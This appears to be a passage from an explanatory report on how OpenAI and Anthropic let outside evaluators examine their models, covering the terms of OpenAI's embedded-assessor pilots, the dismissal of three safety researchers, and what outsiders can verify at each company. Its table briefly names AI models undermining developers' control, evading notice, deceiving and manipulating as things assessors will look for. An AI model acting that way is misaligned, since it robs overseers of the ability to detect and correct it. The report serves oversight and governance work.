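OpenAI's outside evaluators have worked under tighter control. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, as METR disclosed at the top of it. OpenAI did give METR useful access, including the final model, a variant without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

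On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a gate failed, since waiting mainly protects the company.

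In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) each give the terms of that organisation's agreement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for all four.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
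|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
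| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's terms are described in the most detail. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one internal model, along with selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which discourages OpenAI from refusing without good reason.

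OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. It could therefore find a serious flaw in how OpenAI tests such a model and be unable to tell the public. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see them.

Apollo Research has a different restriction. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a team had skipped a test, Apollo would need a log or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. This protects OpenAI from one person's mistake, but it also excludes the kind of evidence that exposed the test in India. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction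 just because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Many safety researchers consider the programme much weaker than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. His view seems fair. A six-week pilot can't provide ongoing access, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of the promise.

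### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Between the pledge and the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked closely with outside organisations. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of a security incident. Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to people who monitor them. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the programme for writing safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

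All three denied wrongdoing. Korbak and Balesni said they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's account, and that she had reported it within minutes. They also denied leaking a story to the press.

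OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the policies were clear. Both could be partly right, since a company can have firm rules on confidential documents and unsettled ones on working with outside investigators. An outsider can't decide between them without seeing the policies and the investigation's findings.

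The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI has since gone ahead with assessors, including METR, so the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissal to end that work has not come true. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, the request about how employees may work with outside groups deserves an answer, because an engineer who doesn't know which conversations are allowed will probably say less to an assessor, who may then never learn which log to ask for.

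### What outsiders can check at each company

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | System cards | System cards, and a risk report every three to six months |
| Who judges the results | Company leadership, with the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside review | Four embedded pilots, agreed in November 2026 | Reviews by METR; compulsory only under two conditions |
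| Who sees unredacted findings or reports | A committee of the foundation's board, for Transluce's pilot | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees, for risk reports |

Anthropic's arrangement has been more informative so far, mainly because METR has published criticism of its reports. OpenAI's pilots may narrow the gap, since some cover training runs and monitoring in detail. Both companies let outsiders examine whether the tests measure the right thing. METR's criticism of the survey and the comparison of the two August reports show that this can be useful.

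It is harder to check which model the tests covered. METR says it received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a customer cannot confirm that the model answering their questions is the same one. A signed test result from an enclave could link the tested model to the one the customer is using.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a bad result affects a release. Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that a review stopped would normally leave no public record. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain the decision to proceed, but it does not require a count of releases that a review delayed or changed. METR can disagree with Anthropic's reasoning, and Transluce can report to an OpenAI board committee, but neither can block a launch.

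Both companies could publish a register with one line for each review: the model's hash, the dates of the tests and the first outside use, the decision, and the name of anyone who overruled it. The entries would reveal very little about how the models work, and a company could delay entries for unreleased products. Such a register would have shown that the model in the Indian test was in use without an approval, and Toner could have looked up the three enhancements before the meeting.
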